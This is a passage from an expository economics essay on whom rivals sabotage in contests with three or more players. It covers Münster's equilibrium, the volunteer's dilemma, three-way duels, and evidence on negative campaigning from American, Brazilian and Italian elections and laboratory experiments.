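The opposite can happen when the leader is far ahead and damage does not diminish. Suppose Ann has an 80 percent chance of winning and Bob and Carol have 10 percent each. Bob's gain from a unit of sabotage against Ann is proportional to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If Carol's attacks bring Ann down to 60 percent and leave Bob and Carol with 20 percent each, Bob's gain becomes proportional to 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Bob now has more reason to attack Ann because he has a more realistic chance of winning. With Gumbel luck, attacks on a leader reinforce one another until the leader's chance has fallen to one half. Below that, each attack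 makes the next slightly less worthwhile.

Münster's equal-chances equilibrium does not fully determine who attacks whom. In the example with the 1.5 cost ratio, Bob could aim all 12 units of his sabotage at Ann while Carol aimed 10 at Ann and 2 at Bob, provided Ann moved one unit of hers from Bob to Carol. Each contestant would still do and suffer as much sabotage in total as before. Münster describes this as a coordination problem, and since each contestant's total is fixed, nobody can use this flexibility to contribute less.

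### More than one prize

The leader is the best target because there is only one prize. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol compete for two equal promotions, so Carol only needs to avoid coming last. If she has a 40 percent chance of beating Ann and an 80 percent chance of beating Bob, she comes last 12 percent of the time. Raising her chance against Ann by ten percentage points lowers this to 10 percent, while raising her chance against Bob by the same amount lowers it to 6 percent. Carol will probably lose to Ann anyway, so her promotion depends mostly on beating Bob.

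*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* covers the cases in between. With prizes *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ for first, second and third place, a contestant's expected prize is

*W*₂ + (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × Pr(first) − (*W*₂ − *W*₃) × Pr(last).

The stronger rival is the better target if second place pays no more than third, because only the chance of coming first matters. If second place pays as much as first, sabotaging the weaker rival is better under most common distributions of luck. Between these extremes, the better target depends on how luck is distributed and on the sizes of the gaps between first and second prize and between second and third. When the second prize is large enough that contestants target weaker rivals, each contestant may sabotage only one rival, and the ablest contestant is more likely to win than in a winner-take-all contest.

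Knockout contests are another exception, because a contestant may care about a rival they have not met yet. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) examines a four-player contest in which the ablest player may interfere in the other semi-final to get a weaker opponent in the final. The other three try to influence only their own semi-finals. Here the leader sabotages a potential rival, presumably because she is the most likely to reach the final and benefit from it.

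### Does a larger field protect the leader?

Konrad argues that sabotage fades as the field grows, while Münster's argument is about whom it hits. With Gumbel luck, both effects appear in the gain from destroying a unit of a rival's output, *pᵢpⱼ*/*β*. The saboteur's own chance of winning, *pᵢ*, shrinks as more contestants compete for the prize, which is the dispersion effect. The gain also rises with the victim's chance, *pⱼ*, so the leader is the best target. A saboteur in a large field may therefore do very little sabotage and still aim all of it at the leader.

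Münster concludes that as the number of contestants grows, they can have equal chances only if their abilities are increasingly similar. This follows from his formulas when at least two contestants are strong, but not when only one is. With *n* contestants, of whom *l* are strong, the largest possible cost ratio is 1 + *n*/[*l*(*n* − 2)] if *l* is at least two. If only one is strong, it is 1 + *n*(*n* − 2)/(*n*² − 2*n* + 2). The table gives these limits.

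| Number of contestants | One strong contestant | Two strong contestants | Half the field strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.02 |

A larger field makes it slightly easier to pull down a lone leader. In Münster's equal-chances equilibrium, each contestant's total sabotage is 1/(*n* − 1) of their own effort, the same fraction that governs the dispersion effect in the lottery contest. If all *n* − 1 pursuers direct their sabotage at the leader, together they destroy as much output as one of them produces, however many there are. A leader who produces twice as much as each pursuer can therefore lose about half her output and end up level with them. If there are two leaders, the pursuers have to divide roughly the same amount of sabotage between them, so neither loses as much.

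This result depends on the assumption in Münster's example that the first small amount of sabotage costs almost nothing, so every pursuer contributes something, however large the field. Münster notes that there may be no sabotage in a large field if even the first unit is costly.

Suppose the prize and the role of luck are the same as in the first example, and each unit of sabotage costs 2. The leader has a 50 percent chance of winning, and her pursuers split the remaining chance equally. With nine pursuers, each gains 4.5 from a first unit of sabotage against the leader but only 0.5 from a unit against another pursuer, so they sabotage only the leader. With more than twenty pursuers, the gain from sabotaging the leader also falls below 2, so no pursuer has a reason to sabotage anyone, although the first unit against the leader would still gain them about 40 in total.

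## One decisive strike: the three-way duel and the volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes a single act is enough to remove the leader. If one competitor for a casino licence gives the city proof of the favourite's fraud, and the city disqualifies the favourite, a second competitor with the same proof has nothing left to do. This is best-shot supply, in which only the largest contribution counts. A trailing competitor that can remove the leader may gain enough to justify carrying out the whole act alone, unlike one that can only weaken the leader slightly, but it would still prefer that someone else did it.

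### Waiting for someone else

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, models this choice. Each of *n* players gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and each player who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They choose without knowing what the others will do. A player should act if they expect nobody else to and do nothing otherwise, so neither choice is always best. One example in Diekmann (1993) is a privileged group, in Olson's sense, with two or more members who could each supply the good.

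If nothing distinguishes the players, the natural equilibrium is one in which they all act with the same probability. They need not roll dice, as long as none of them can predict the others. Let *q* be the probability that a player holds back. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Holding back yields *b* unless all *n* − 1 others hold back too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average. Players are undecided only if these are equal, which requires *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*. Each player therefore acts with probability

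1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)),

and nobody acts with probability *qⁿ*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table applies this to trailing competitors who can each remove the leader at a cost of $10 million. In the two middle columns, each competitor gains $20 million if the leader is removed, however many competitors there are. In the last column, they split a total gain of $60 million equally.

| Trailing competitors | Chance that each acts, gaining $20 million each | Chance that nobody acts, gaining $20 million each | Chance that nobody acts, splitting $60 million |
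|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 80% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 100% |

When each gains $20 million, a competitor is indifferent between acting and holding back only if the chance that nobody else acts is exactly one half. This holds for a group of any size, so each member of a larger group must hold back more often. The chance that nobody at all acts is half the chance that any given competitor holds back, so it rises towards one half as the group grows.

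The chance of a free ride does not raise a player's expected payoff here. Every player expects *b* − *c*, the same as from acting, because the gains when somebody else acts only offset the losses when nobody does.

In Diekmann's game, every player gets the full benefit however many players there are, but rivals for one prize have to share it. In the last column, the dispersion effect therefore adds to the temptation to wait. With six competitors, each one's share falls to $10 million, which is what the strike costs. With more than six, nobody would strike even if they were sure that nobody else would.

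Part of the problem is that two competitors may both pay for a strike that only one needed to make. They could avoid this by asking for volunteers in secret and picking one to act and bear the cost. If each competitor gains $20 million from the strike, this arrangement roughly halves the chance that nobody acts, to 11 percent for two competitors, 17 percent for three and 22 percent for five. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that inaction still becomes more likely as the group grows.

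### When everyone knows who will act

The volunteer's dilemma also has *n* equilibria in which one player acts for certain and the rest do nothing. The actor would lose *b* − *c* by stopping, and the others would waste *c* by joining in. Diekmann notes that players usually can't reach these equilibria without coordination, since each would prefer that someone else act. But rivals in a contest are seldom identical, and their differences can determine which of them acts.

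In the earlier lottery contest, the scores are 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the prize is worth 100. If a strike eliminates the leader, the runner-up's chance of winning rises from 30 to 50 percent, the third contestant's from 20 to 33 and the last one's from 10 to 17, so their gains are worth 20, 13.3 and 6.7. If the strike costs 15, only the runner-up gains more than it spends. It knows that nobody else will strike, so it does, and the leader is certain to be eliminated.

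Lowering the cost of a strike can make it less certain to happen. Suppose the strike now costs only 10. The third contestant would also be willing to strike if the runner-up did not, so the runner-up may leave it to the third contestant. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, the runner-up strikes with a probability of 25 percent and the third contestant with a probability of 50 percent, so the leader survives with a probability of 37.5 percent.

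Oddly, the contestant with less to gain acts more often, because each one's probability of acting has to keep the *other* undecided, and it takes a greater chance of help to make the runner-up hesitate. Two rivals seem unlikely to arrive at these probabilities by themselves. They would probably both expect the runner-up to act because it has more at stake.

A lower cost can also show which rival will act, for instance if the third contestant already has the incriminating documents and the runner-up would have to hire investigators. If one rival has the larger stake and the other the lower cost, it is again unclear which of them will act.

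The others can also settle who acts by publicly giving up the means to act. If the third contestant hands its documents back to the leader, the runner-up knows that nobody else will act, so it does. A promise not to act is less convincing, because the third contestant would want to break it if the runner-up did nothing. With two players, this is the game of chicken, in which a driver wins by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If both rivals give up the means to strike, the leader is safe, just as both drivers crash if they both throw away their steering wheels.

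Rivals who can watch one another may also wait. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that they must then decide how long to hold out in the hope that someone else will volunteer. Whoever suffers most from the delay has the most reason to give in first. This works only if there is enough time, because a leader close to winning may win while its pursuers wait for one another.

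### Larger groups in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, although the theory predicts the opposite.

Goeree and colleagues account for this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the difference in payoff is small. These mistakes keep the volunteering rate from falling towards zero as the group grows. If ten people each volunteer 20 percent of the time, for example, nobody volunteers in only 11 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent at the equilibrium rate of about 7 percent. The subjects also differed considerably in how willing they were to volunteer, and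 a bigger group is more likely to include somebody willing.

A leader should therefore not rely much on many pursuers all waiting for one another. The experiment is less relevant to the dispersion effect, because its subjects were not dividing a rival's lost chances among themselves. Noise of this kind rarely produces mistakes as expensive as a firm spending $10 million to gain $6 million.

### The three-way duel

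In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone is better off once somebody has acted, but this may not hold if the survivors then have to fight one another. The standard illustration is a three-person duel, or truel. Futility Closet (2010) retells a version from David Silverman's puzzle book *Your Move* (1971), where Silverman asked whether it held a lesson for international relations.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol take turns shooting at one another's balloons, and whoever has the last unbroken balloon wins. Ferguson traces the custom of using balloons to a 1946 puzzle in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*. Ann always hits, Bob hits two thirds of the time and Carol hits one third of the time. Carol shoots first, then Bob, then Ann, and they repeat this order. They may miss on purpose.

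The first step is to work out what happens when two are left. If the one who shoots first has hit rate *x* and the other has *y*, the first wins at once with probability *x*. If both miss, they are back where they started. The first shooter's chance *f* therefore satisfies *f* = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*f*, which gives

*f* = *x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*).

Carol beats Bob 3/7 of the time if she shoots first but only 1/7 of the time if he does. She beats Ann 1/3 of the time if she shoots first and never if Ann does.

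Now suppose Carol deliberately misses. Bob must shoot at Ann, because Ann would rather be left with Carol than with him and is about to shoot at him without fail. Two thirds of the time Bob hits, and Carol has the first shot against him. One third of the time he misses, Ann hits him, and Carol has the first shot against Ann. Her chance of winning is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63,

or about 40 percent. Bob's is 38 percent and Ann's is 22. If Carol shoots in earnest and misses, she is in the same position as if she had missed on purpose, so only the consequences of a hit matter.

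| Carol's first shot | Her chance of winning after a hit | Her overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate miss | – | 25/63, or 39.7% |
| At Ann | 1/7 | 59/189, or 31.2% |
| At Bob | 0 | 50/189, or 26.5% |

Carol holds back because a hit on Ann would lower Carol's chance of winning from 40 percent to 14 and raise Bob's from 38 percent to 86. Her shots are free, so she isn't saving money, and she would hold back even if Bob could remove Ann only with a lucky shot. Removing the leader helped every other contestant in the lottery contest, but here it hurts the weakest one, because the runner-up then aims at her instead of the leader.

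Bob, the runner-up, acts in self-defence. If he is the leader's best target, he cannot safely wait, which gives the weakest contestant a second reason to let him strike the leader.

### When the weakest contestant should help

Carol should shoot at Ann only if she is more likely to win a duel with Bob, in which Bob shoots first, than to win by letting Ann and Bob fight. With the hit rates above, her chances are 14 percent in the duel and 40 percent if she waits, so she should wait. But suppose Bob hits only 20 percent of the time and Carol 10 percent, while Ann still never misses. Carol would then beat Bob 29 percent of the time after removing Ann, but would win only 15 percent of the time by waiting, since Bob is unlikely to stop Ann, so she should shoot at Ann. Ferguson reports a solution of the sequential game in which the weakest contestant always fires into the ground while three remain,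 but this example shows that the rule has exceptions when the leader is far ahead of both pursuers.

The order of shooting matters too. In a version that the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, chance decides who shoots next. Removing the leader therefore does not automatically give the remaining rival the next shot, and Ferguson finds that both weaker contestants aim at the strongest. With hit rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent, the strongest wins 30 percent of the time, the middle one 33 percent and the weakest 37 percent. When the order is fixed and the two stronger contestants are equally likely to start, the weakest holds back and wins 48 percent of the time.

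Even in Shubik's version, the weakest contestant gains little by joining in. If it held fire until one of the others was out, it would win 36 percent of the time instead of 37. A small charge for each shot would keep it out and leave the runner-up to face the leader alone. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* (2006) reviews both versions and likewise finds that the best shooter is not necessarily the most likely to win.

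### Who is the next target?

In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) show that when contestants never miss, a truce among all three is never an equilibrium, because somebody always does better by shooting. They assume that each contestant cares most about surviving, then about having as few surviving opponents as possible, and finally about which opponent survives. Their analysis builds on work by Kilgour and Brams from 1997.

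An enforceable agreement can sustain a truce if all three contestants shoot at once, because two who plot against the third cannot stop it from shooting one of them at the same moment. The agreement cannot sustain a truce if they take turns, because the first shooter can remove a rival before that rival can shoot back. The outcome also depends on whom each contestant regards as the main enemy. If Bob and Carol both regard Ann as the main enemy, and Ann regards Bob as hers, Carol is the sole survivor of the turn-taking game whenever it lasts more than one round. All three are perfect shots, and Carol survives because neither of the others regards her as the main enemy.

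Even without enforcement, Bossert and colleagues see some deterrent to breaking a truce when everyone shoots at once and the game has several rounds. A contestant who shoots one rival still faces the other, and in the next round the two shoot each other.

A runner-up who removes the leader may have more to fear than a weak contestant who does so, because the runner-up takes over the lead. Suppose that whoever removes the leader becomes the new leader and is just as easy to remove, and that everyone prefers leading to trailing and trailing to being removed. A single pursuer will strike, because nobody is left to strike back. With two pursuers, neither will strike, because the other would then remove the new leader. With three, a strike is safe again, because the two remaining pursuers would each be deterred in the same way. In general, a strike is safe when the number of pursuers is odd and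 unsafe when it is even. Real rivals are hardly that sure of one another's reasoning, but the example shows that the fear of being removed next depends on whether the next attacker has the same fear.

Contestants who fear becoming the next target may work less in the early rounds. They may also help their rivals early on, or even sabotage themselves, as people who find being sabotaged painful do in a model Chowdhury and Gürtler describe.

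### What the two games leave out

In Diekmann's model, a single volunteer always succeeds. If each strike instead works with probability *s*, independently of the others, a second strike can help, but each strike is worth less. The original formula still gives the leader's chance of survival, with *c* replaced by *c*/*s*. If a strike costs $10 million and stopping the leader is worth $20 million to each of three competitors, the leader's chance of survival is 35 percent when strikes always succeed and 49 percent when they succeed 80 percent of the time. At a success rate of 50 percent, the expected gain from a strike is at most its cost, so nobody has a positive reason to strike. A strike may also only delay the leader, as can happen with attacks on nuclear sites, and the pursuers then face the same choice again.

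The volunteer's dilemma also ends as soon as somebody acts. If the victim can still retaliate after the strike, that retaliation is easy to include in *c*. An attack by the next rival is not easy to include, because the danger depends on who else is left and on how much the attacker has weakened itself. The truel models this danger, but its shots cost nothing, so it cannot show when a contestant would rather save its money for its own effort.

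In a truel, a contestant also cannot win by effort, only by eliminating everybody else. A firm, by contrast, can overtake the leader by making a better product, and a candidate can win an election without driving anyone out of it. If the leader is about to win outright, Carol cannot count on Ann and Bob to wear each other down first. But the possibility of winning by effort also makes it less urgent for Bob to shoot, since Ann may ignore him and win that way.

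Finally, everyone in a truel sees who shot at whom and knows how well each contestant shoots. A covert saboteur could remove the leader without retaliation from the leader's friends, though the runner-up would remain just as dangerous. Uncertainty about skill could make contestants more or less willing to shoot. Carol might shoot at Ann because she underestimates Bob, or Bob might wait because he wrongly believes that Ann will aim at Carol.

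## Elections with three or more candidates: who attacks and who benefits

As in a truel, everyone in an election can see who attacks whom, but a candidate can also win by attracting supporters. Political scientists call it negative campaigning when a candidate criticises an opponent instead of promoting their own merits. This is directed sabotage even if the criticism is true, since it aims to reduce one chosen rival's votes. Researchers can count these attacks because they happen in public, which makes negative campaigning the best-documented directed sabotage outside the laboratory.

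### Attacking the stronger of two opponents

Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, model an election for a single office, won by whoever gets the most votes. Positive campaigning wins over undecided voters. Negative campaigning makes some of an opponent's supporters undecided but also puts off some of the attacker's own supporters (backlash). Each candidate chooses how much of each to do and, according to *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, tries to maximise their lead over their opponent.

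Suppose Ann has the support of 40 percent of voters, Bob 30 and Carol 15, and the other 15 percent are undecided. An attack lowers the victim's support by four points and the attacker's by one. If Bob attacks Ann, her lead over him falls from ten points to seven. If he attacks Carol, Ann's lead over him rises to eleven, and Ann may also win over some of the voters Carol loses. Bob was already ahead of Carol, so he gains nothing in return for the point he loses. Carol has little reason to attack anyone. Attacking Ann would bring Carol closer to Ann, but Carol would then be 16 points behind Bob instead of 15.

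Skaperdas and Grofman show that in any three-candidate contest, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents. All negative campaigning therefore comes from the front-runner or targets them. A candidate in a distant third campaigns only positively, which leaves only the runner-up to attack the front-runner. In a two-candidate race, the front-runner campaigns more positively and less negatively than the opponent.

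Candidates in this model have two reasons not to attack. One is the dispersion effect, which requires a third candidate who can benefit from the attack without taking part. The other is backlash, which hurts the attacker even in a two-candidate race. Most evidence from real campaigns does not separate the two effects.

### Fewer attack ads in crowded primaries

American general elections rarely have more than two serious candidates, so Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, studied primaries, in which candidates of the same party compete for its nomination. Their main sample was 343 primaries for the House, the Senate and governorships in 2002, 2004 and 2008, all with at least two candidates and some television advertising. Coders at the Wisconsin Advertising Project had recorded whether each ad promoted a candidate, attacked an opponent or did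 both. The table shows how often ads were negative, counting only candidates who won at least 10 percent of the vote as viable.

| Viable candidates | Ads that attack at all | Ads that only attack | Number of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 291,419 |
| 3 | 18% | 8% | 232,284 |
| 4 | 17% | 8% | 45,465 |
| 5 or more | 12% | 0% | 5,672 |

Gandhi and colleagues find that ads in two-candidate races are about 25 percentage points more likely to attack somebody than ads in races with more candidates, after controlling for the type of office, the party, the year, the candidate's experience and the time left before the vote. They also say that adding three more competitors brings negativity close to zero, but that holds only for ads that do nothing but attack, and it is based on about 1 percent of the ads. In races with that many candidates, about one ad in eight still attacked somebody.

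Nearly all of the decline in the share of negative ads comes with the third candidate, and a fourth hardly changes it. The saboteur's 1/(*n* − 1) share in the lobbying contest also falls most with the third contestant, but it falls noticeably again with the fourth.

Candidates with no real chance seem to matter much less. When we count every name on the ballot, the unadjusted gap between two-candidate races and the rest shrinks from 23 points to about 15, and races with four names are almost as negative as races with two. This is what one would expect if serious candidates worry only about losing votes to one another.

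The number of candidates isn't random. An incumbent may deter challengers and also be an easy target, because the incumbent's record is well known. But two-candidate races were more negative whether or not an incumbent was running, by 16 points with one and 20 without. Close races may also discourage entry and become more bitter. When Gandhi and colleagues matched races with similar margins of victory, two-candidate races were still more negative, but the difference was smaller, at about 10 percent.

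The value of the nomination seems to matter too. The number of candidates made a difference of 23 points in districts where both of the last two general elections had been close, but no statistically detectable difference where the party had lost both by more than ten points. Some candidates in those losing districts may be running to become better known, with little hope of taking office.

Another possible explanation is that primary candidates have an unspoken agreement to stay positive, because attacking a fellow party member in a crowded race may make enemies of several local politicians at once. If so, the first attack should end the agreement, and crowded races should then be as negative as two-candidate ones. But in two-candidate races, the opponent responded to an attack with a negative ad 51 percent of the time, while in three-candidate races at least one of the two opponents did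 so only 21 percent of the time.

This is fairly good evidence against a truce. In a three-candidate race, one of the attacker's two opponents may not have been the target, but the other presumably was, and had as much reason to be angry as the target in a two-candidate race. It is weaker evidence for the dispersion effect, because a target who retaliates also risks backlash, and disgusted voters can turn to a third candidate who has attacked nobody.

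### Who attacked whom in Brazil

The American data do not record whom an ad attacks. Nakaguma and Souza (2022), in *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, used lawsuits from 10,461 Brazilian mayoral races in 2012 and 2016 to identify who was attacked. Brazilian law gives candidates a right of reply to slanderous, defamatory or false accusations. A candidate attacked on television, for example, can sue for some of the attacker's airtime, and a judge must rule within 72 hours.

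In their model, a successful attack takes a fraction *φ* of the victim's support, which the other two candidates split equally, regardless of who attacked. The candidates' luck follows a Gumbel distribution, as in the promotion tournament. If *s* is a candidate's initial support and *p* their chance of winning, a small attack by *i* on *j* raises *i*'s chance by approximately

1.5*φsⱼpᵢpⱼ*.

With two candidates, the attacker gains everything the victim loses, and the 1.5 becomes 2. The front-runner and the runner-up have the same *pᵢpⱼ* when they attack each other, but the front-runner has more support to lose, so the runner-up gains more from attacking. The runner-up should therefore be the most aggressive candidate, and everyone should prefer to attack their strongest opponent. A stronger third candidate lowers the chances of the top two, so they gain less from attacking each other.

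The lawsuits fit all of these predictions. Runners-up attacked most often, front-runners were the most frequent targets, and the top two attacked each other less when the third candidate was stronger. This last result is useful because it does not depend on comparing races with different numbers of candidates. But a stronger third candidate also gives voters who dislike dirty tactics a better alternative, so backlash could be part of the reason the top two held back.

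Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of attacks, since a leading candidate may have better lawyers or more reason to sue. Nakaguma and Souza partly address this by comparing candidates who narrowly finished second in the previous election with those who narrowly finished third. The two groups had almost the same support, but the runners-up were about two percentage points more likely to be attacked in the next election, 160 percent above the rate for third-placed candidates. Runners-up are also more likely to run again, but the researchers find that this alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

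Brazilian municipalities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a runoff if no candidate wins in the first round. The first round resembles a promotion contest with two prizes, so the front-runner is not necessarily the best target. Nakaguma and Souza find that third-placed candidates are more aggressive under this system, and that attacks between the second- and third-placed candidates are much more common.

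The Brazilian evidence on the number of candidates is less clear. The chance that a given candidate attacked a given opponent was 5.4 percent in two-candidate races, 2.8 percent in three-candidate races and 1.8 percent in larger ones. However, a candidate in a three-candidate race has two opponents, which makes 5.6 attacks per hundred candidates, about the same as the 5.4 in two-candidate races. These are raw figures, and attacks were more common in larger and richer municipalities. If those places also attract more candidates, the comparison could hide a real decline in attacks per candidate.

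### An experiment in an Italian mayoral race

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, measured directly who gains and who loses from an attack. In 2015 they persuaded Armando Lamberti, a candidate for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni in southern Italy, to let them run part of his campaign as an experiment. His two main opponents were the incumbent and a centre-left challenger. Twenty volunteers went door to door with one of two leaflets. One promised more transparency and better local services under Lamberti, and the other blamed the incumbent for waste, high taxes and debt.

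The researchers randomly assigned 18 of the town's 55 precincts to the positive message, 18 to the negative one and 19 to no visits. Lamberti approved both messages but didn't know which precincts would get which. The differences below are between precincts that received the negative message and those that received the positive one.

| Candidate | Average vote share in visited precincts | Difference with the negative message |
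|---|---|---|
| Lamberti, the attacker | 14.7% | −0.8 points |
| The incumbent, the target | 24.5% | −0.4 points |
| The idle challenger | 29.4% | +3.7 points |

Only the candidate who did nothing clearly benefited. With so few precincts, the losses of the attacker and the target are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the idle challenger's gain could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to seven points. Galasso and colleagues also find a gain of more than three points when they compare the negative precincts with those that had no visits, so the gain comes from the attack itself and not from any harm that Lamberti's positive message did to the idle challenger.

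However, the attacker and the target together lost only 1.2 points, so about 2.5 points of the idle challenger's 3.7-point gain must have come from minor candidates or from chance. The contrast between the messages was also rather mild. In a survey after the election, 35 percent of voters in the negative precincts described the campaign as negative, compared with 23 percent in the positive precincts.

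The experiment cannot show why voters moved. Some may have disliked the attack. Others may have believed it and turned to the other challenger, who was more likely to beat the incumbent. Lamberti finished a distant third and missed the runoff. If the incumbent's lost votes had gone to the two challengers in proportion to their existing support, the challenger who did not attack would have received two thirds of them.

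### The same attack with and without a bystander

Galasso and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 2,971 people, who watched campaign videos for an invented mayoral election. Actors played the candidates, who had similar backgrounds and no ideological differences. In the three-candidate version, the researchers told participants that all three candidates had similar chances of winning, so that nobody would abandon their preferred candidate because that candidate seemed bound to lose. One challenger either made positive proposals, attacked the incumbent calmly, or attacked him while shouting and banging on the table. The other two candidates were always positive.

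| Candidate | No attack | Calm attack | Aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two candidates** | | | |
| Attacker | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Target | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |
| **Three candidates** | | | |
| Attacker | 29.4% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Target | 34.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Idle challenger | 35.9% | 53.0% | 54.4% |

In the three-candidate election, the calm attack made the attacker lose 12.4 points and the target lose 4.7, and the idle challenger gained all 17.1. Nearly three quarters of the idle challenger's gain therefore corresponds to the attacker's own loss. The target's loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants who saw the attack were less likely to think that the attacker would make a good mayor or cooperate with neighbouring towns, and more likely to consider him extreme.

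The attack backfired even in the two-candidate election, where there was no bystander, and the attacker lost eight points to his target. Participants could not abstain, so anyone who disliked the attacker had to choose the target. In a real election, some of them might not have voted.

### Separating backlash from free-riding

Suppose an attack costs the target *t* votes and the attacker *b* votes, and a fraction *λ* of the target's lost votes goes to the attacker. The attacker's net gain is then

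*λt* − *b*.

If there are only two candidates and everyone votes, *λ* is one. With a third candidate, *λ* is usually lower, and this drop is the dispersion effect. A candidate who would gain from an attack in a two-candidate race may lose from it in a three-candidate race, even if voters dislike negative campaigning equally in both. But if *b* is greater than *t*, the attack fails with any number of candidates, as it did in the invented election.

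Galasso and colleagues conclude that parties in multiparty systems have an incentive not to attack and to free-ride on other parties' attacks. Their experiments show that a candidate can benefit when two rivals fight. But the target didn't clearly lose votes in either experiment, so there was little damage for the others to benefit from. The idle challenger in the invented election mostly gained from a rival's mistake, which is different from free-riding on sabotage that would have been worthwhile for the whole group.

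Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, observe that attacks decline as the field grows, as the dispersion effect predicts, but they don't observe how each attack affected the votes. Their two-candidate races were full of attack ads, which suggests that candidates expected the ads to work, but the candidates may have been wrong. In *Going Positive*, Malloy and Pearson-Merkowitz find that negative ads never helped the candidates who ran them, although positive ads could. Candidates may also not calculate very carefully. In *Are Candidates Rational When It Comes to Negative Campaigning*, Maier et al. (2022) found that the benefits and drawbacks that German candidates expected from attacking only occasionally explained why their characteristics and circumstances affected their attacks.

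Parties may also attack less because they need one another after the vote. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025), which examines 18 million tweets from 19 countries, notes that attacks in multiparty systems can hurt a party's chances of joining a coalition and can benefit parties that were not involved. More parties could therefore mean fewer attacks even if bystanders gained no votes.

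A cleaner test would take attacks that cause little backlash and compare how common they are in two-candidate and larger races. In American campaigns, independent groups can pay for ads that attack a candidate's rivals. Galasso and colleagues report that attacks by such groups cause less backlash, and that they became more important after the Supreme Court removed restrictions on their advertising in 2010. If these groups also attacked less in crowded primaries, backlash against the candidates would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. All the ads in Gandhi and colleagues' sample ran before the ruling.

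Galasso and colleagues suggest that one candidate might attack the front-runner in return for a promised reward, such as the vice-presidency, from an idle candidate who goes on to win. This would share the burden of sabotage, as Olson's argument requires, but the winner would have little reason to keep the promise after the election.

Backlash is unusually important in elections because the voters who see an attack also choose the winner. A firm that secretly sabotages a competitor's factory loses customers over it only if they find out. Saboteurs who can hide, or who do not need the approval of those watching, therefore have one less reason to hold back than candidates do.

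## Laboratory contests: what people do when they can damage one another

In an election, voters can punish a candidate for an attack they dislike, so it is hard to tell why candidates refrain from attacking. A laboratory contest has no voters, and experimenters can set the number of contestants, the price of sabotage and the damage it does. But the experiments that vary the number of contestants use sabotage that hits every rival at once, and those that let people choose their victims always have three contestants.

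### Group size when sabotage hits everyone

*How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008) reports the experiment on contest size mentioned earlier, in which each act of sabotage lowered every rival's output. Size had "virtually no effect" on behaviour. The model being tested also predicts no effect, so the result need not count against Konrad's prediction that sabotage fades as the field grows.

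Suppose equally good contestants compete for one prize, the highest output wins, and luck adds anything from 0 to 100 units to each contestant's output, with every amount equally likely. Lowering every rival's output by one unit raises a contestant's chance of winning by one percentage point, as does raising their own output by one unit, whether there are two contestants or twenty. The dispersion effect appears only if the saboteur can lower just one rival's output. The gain is then one percentage point divided by the number of rivals. Harbring and Irlenbusch did not study that case, so their result does not test Konrad's prediction.

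In *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, Stäbler (2024) found that sabotage falls as the group grows. He recruited 196 people from a German university's subject pool and put them in fixed groups of three or five for 35 rounds. In each round, a computer decided who would compete, and each member had either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of taking part. Subjects had 200 points to spend on effort and sabotage, and the prize was also worth 200 points, or €18. In 20 of the rounds, they chose how much to spend on each for every possible number of contestants. In the other 15, they made a single choice without knowing the number.

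A subject's score was their effort divided by one plus all the sabotage they received, and their chance of winning was their share of the total score. Each point of sabotage hit every rival. The table shows how much sabotage the model predicts if everyone cares only about money. The last column shows the prediction if each point hit only one chosen rival.

| Contestants | Sabotage each buys | Sabotage each suffers | Sabotage each buys and suffers if a point hits only one rival |
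|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 36.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 31.0 | 7.0 |

Predicted spending on sabotage falls at almost the same rate in both versions, but for different reasons. When a point hits one rival, the other contestants share the gain, but there is no gain to share when it hits everyone equally. Contestants spend less in bigger groups because their attacks overlap, and a further attack does little to a rival whom three others have already hit. Stäbler nevertheless attributes the decline to the dispersion effect, arguing that each contestant still profits from the damage to the others. Each does, but loses more from the damage to their own score.

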